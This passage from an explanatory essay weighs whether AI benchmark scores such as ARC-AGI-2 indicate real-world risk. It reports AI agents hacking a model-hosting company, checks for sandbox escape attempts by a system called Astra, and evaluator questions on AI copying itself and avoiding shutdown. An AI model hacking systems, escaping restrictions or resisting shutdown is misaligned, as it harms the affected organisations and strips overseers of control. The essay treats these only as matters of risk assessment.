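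A low score implies low risk only if the test covers the abilities that could do harm, and a high score doesn't necessarily imply high risk. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that a contest entry called Fields Model had scored 91.25 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning programs can run without an internet connection. A program that only fills in grids on an isolated computer is no threat to anyone, whereas the o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 could search the web and run code for its users, though it scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

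Wiblin also points out that models could complete programming tasks that take a professional a full day but still struggled with complex work in the real world. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by putting AI in charge of simulated vending machines, live events, and a real café and shop with human staff and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the nature of the gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. If the gap is large, high scores on tests with well-defined tasks exaggerate how much good or harm a system could do without help.

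He recorded that assessment on July 3, 2026, before OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is more relevant to risk than a puzzle score because it shows what agents did with access to real systems. ARC Prize collected a little evidence of this kind about Astra. When Astra could write and run its own programs during the games, ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of the restricted environment. This is mildly reassuring, although the games gave Astra no obvious reason to try.

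ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this could not lead to an intelligence explosion, so a good test might produce evidence against his view. Such a test would bear more directly on risk than grid games do, but it wouldn't reveal a system's aims.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. The second group doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but not necessarily that models can reason. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The groups also looked for questions about future events whose answers would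 bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.
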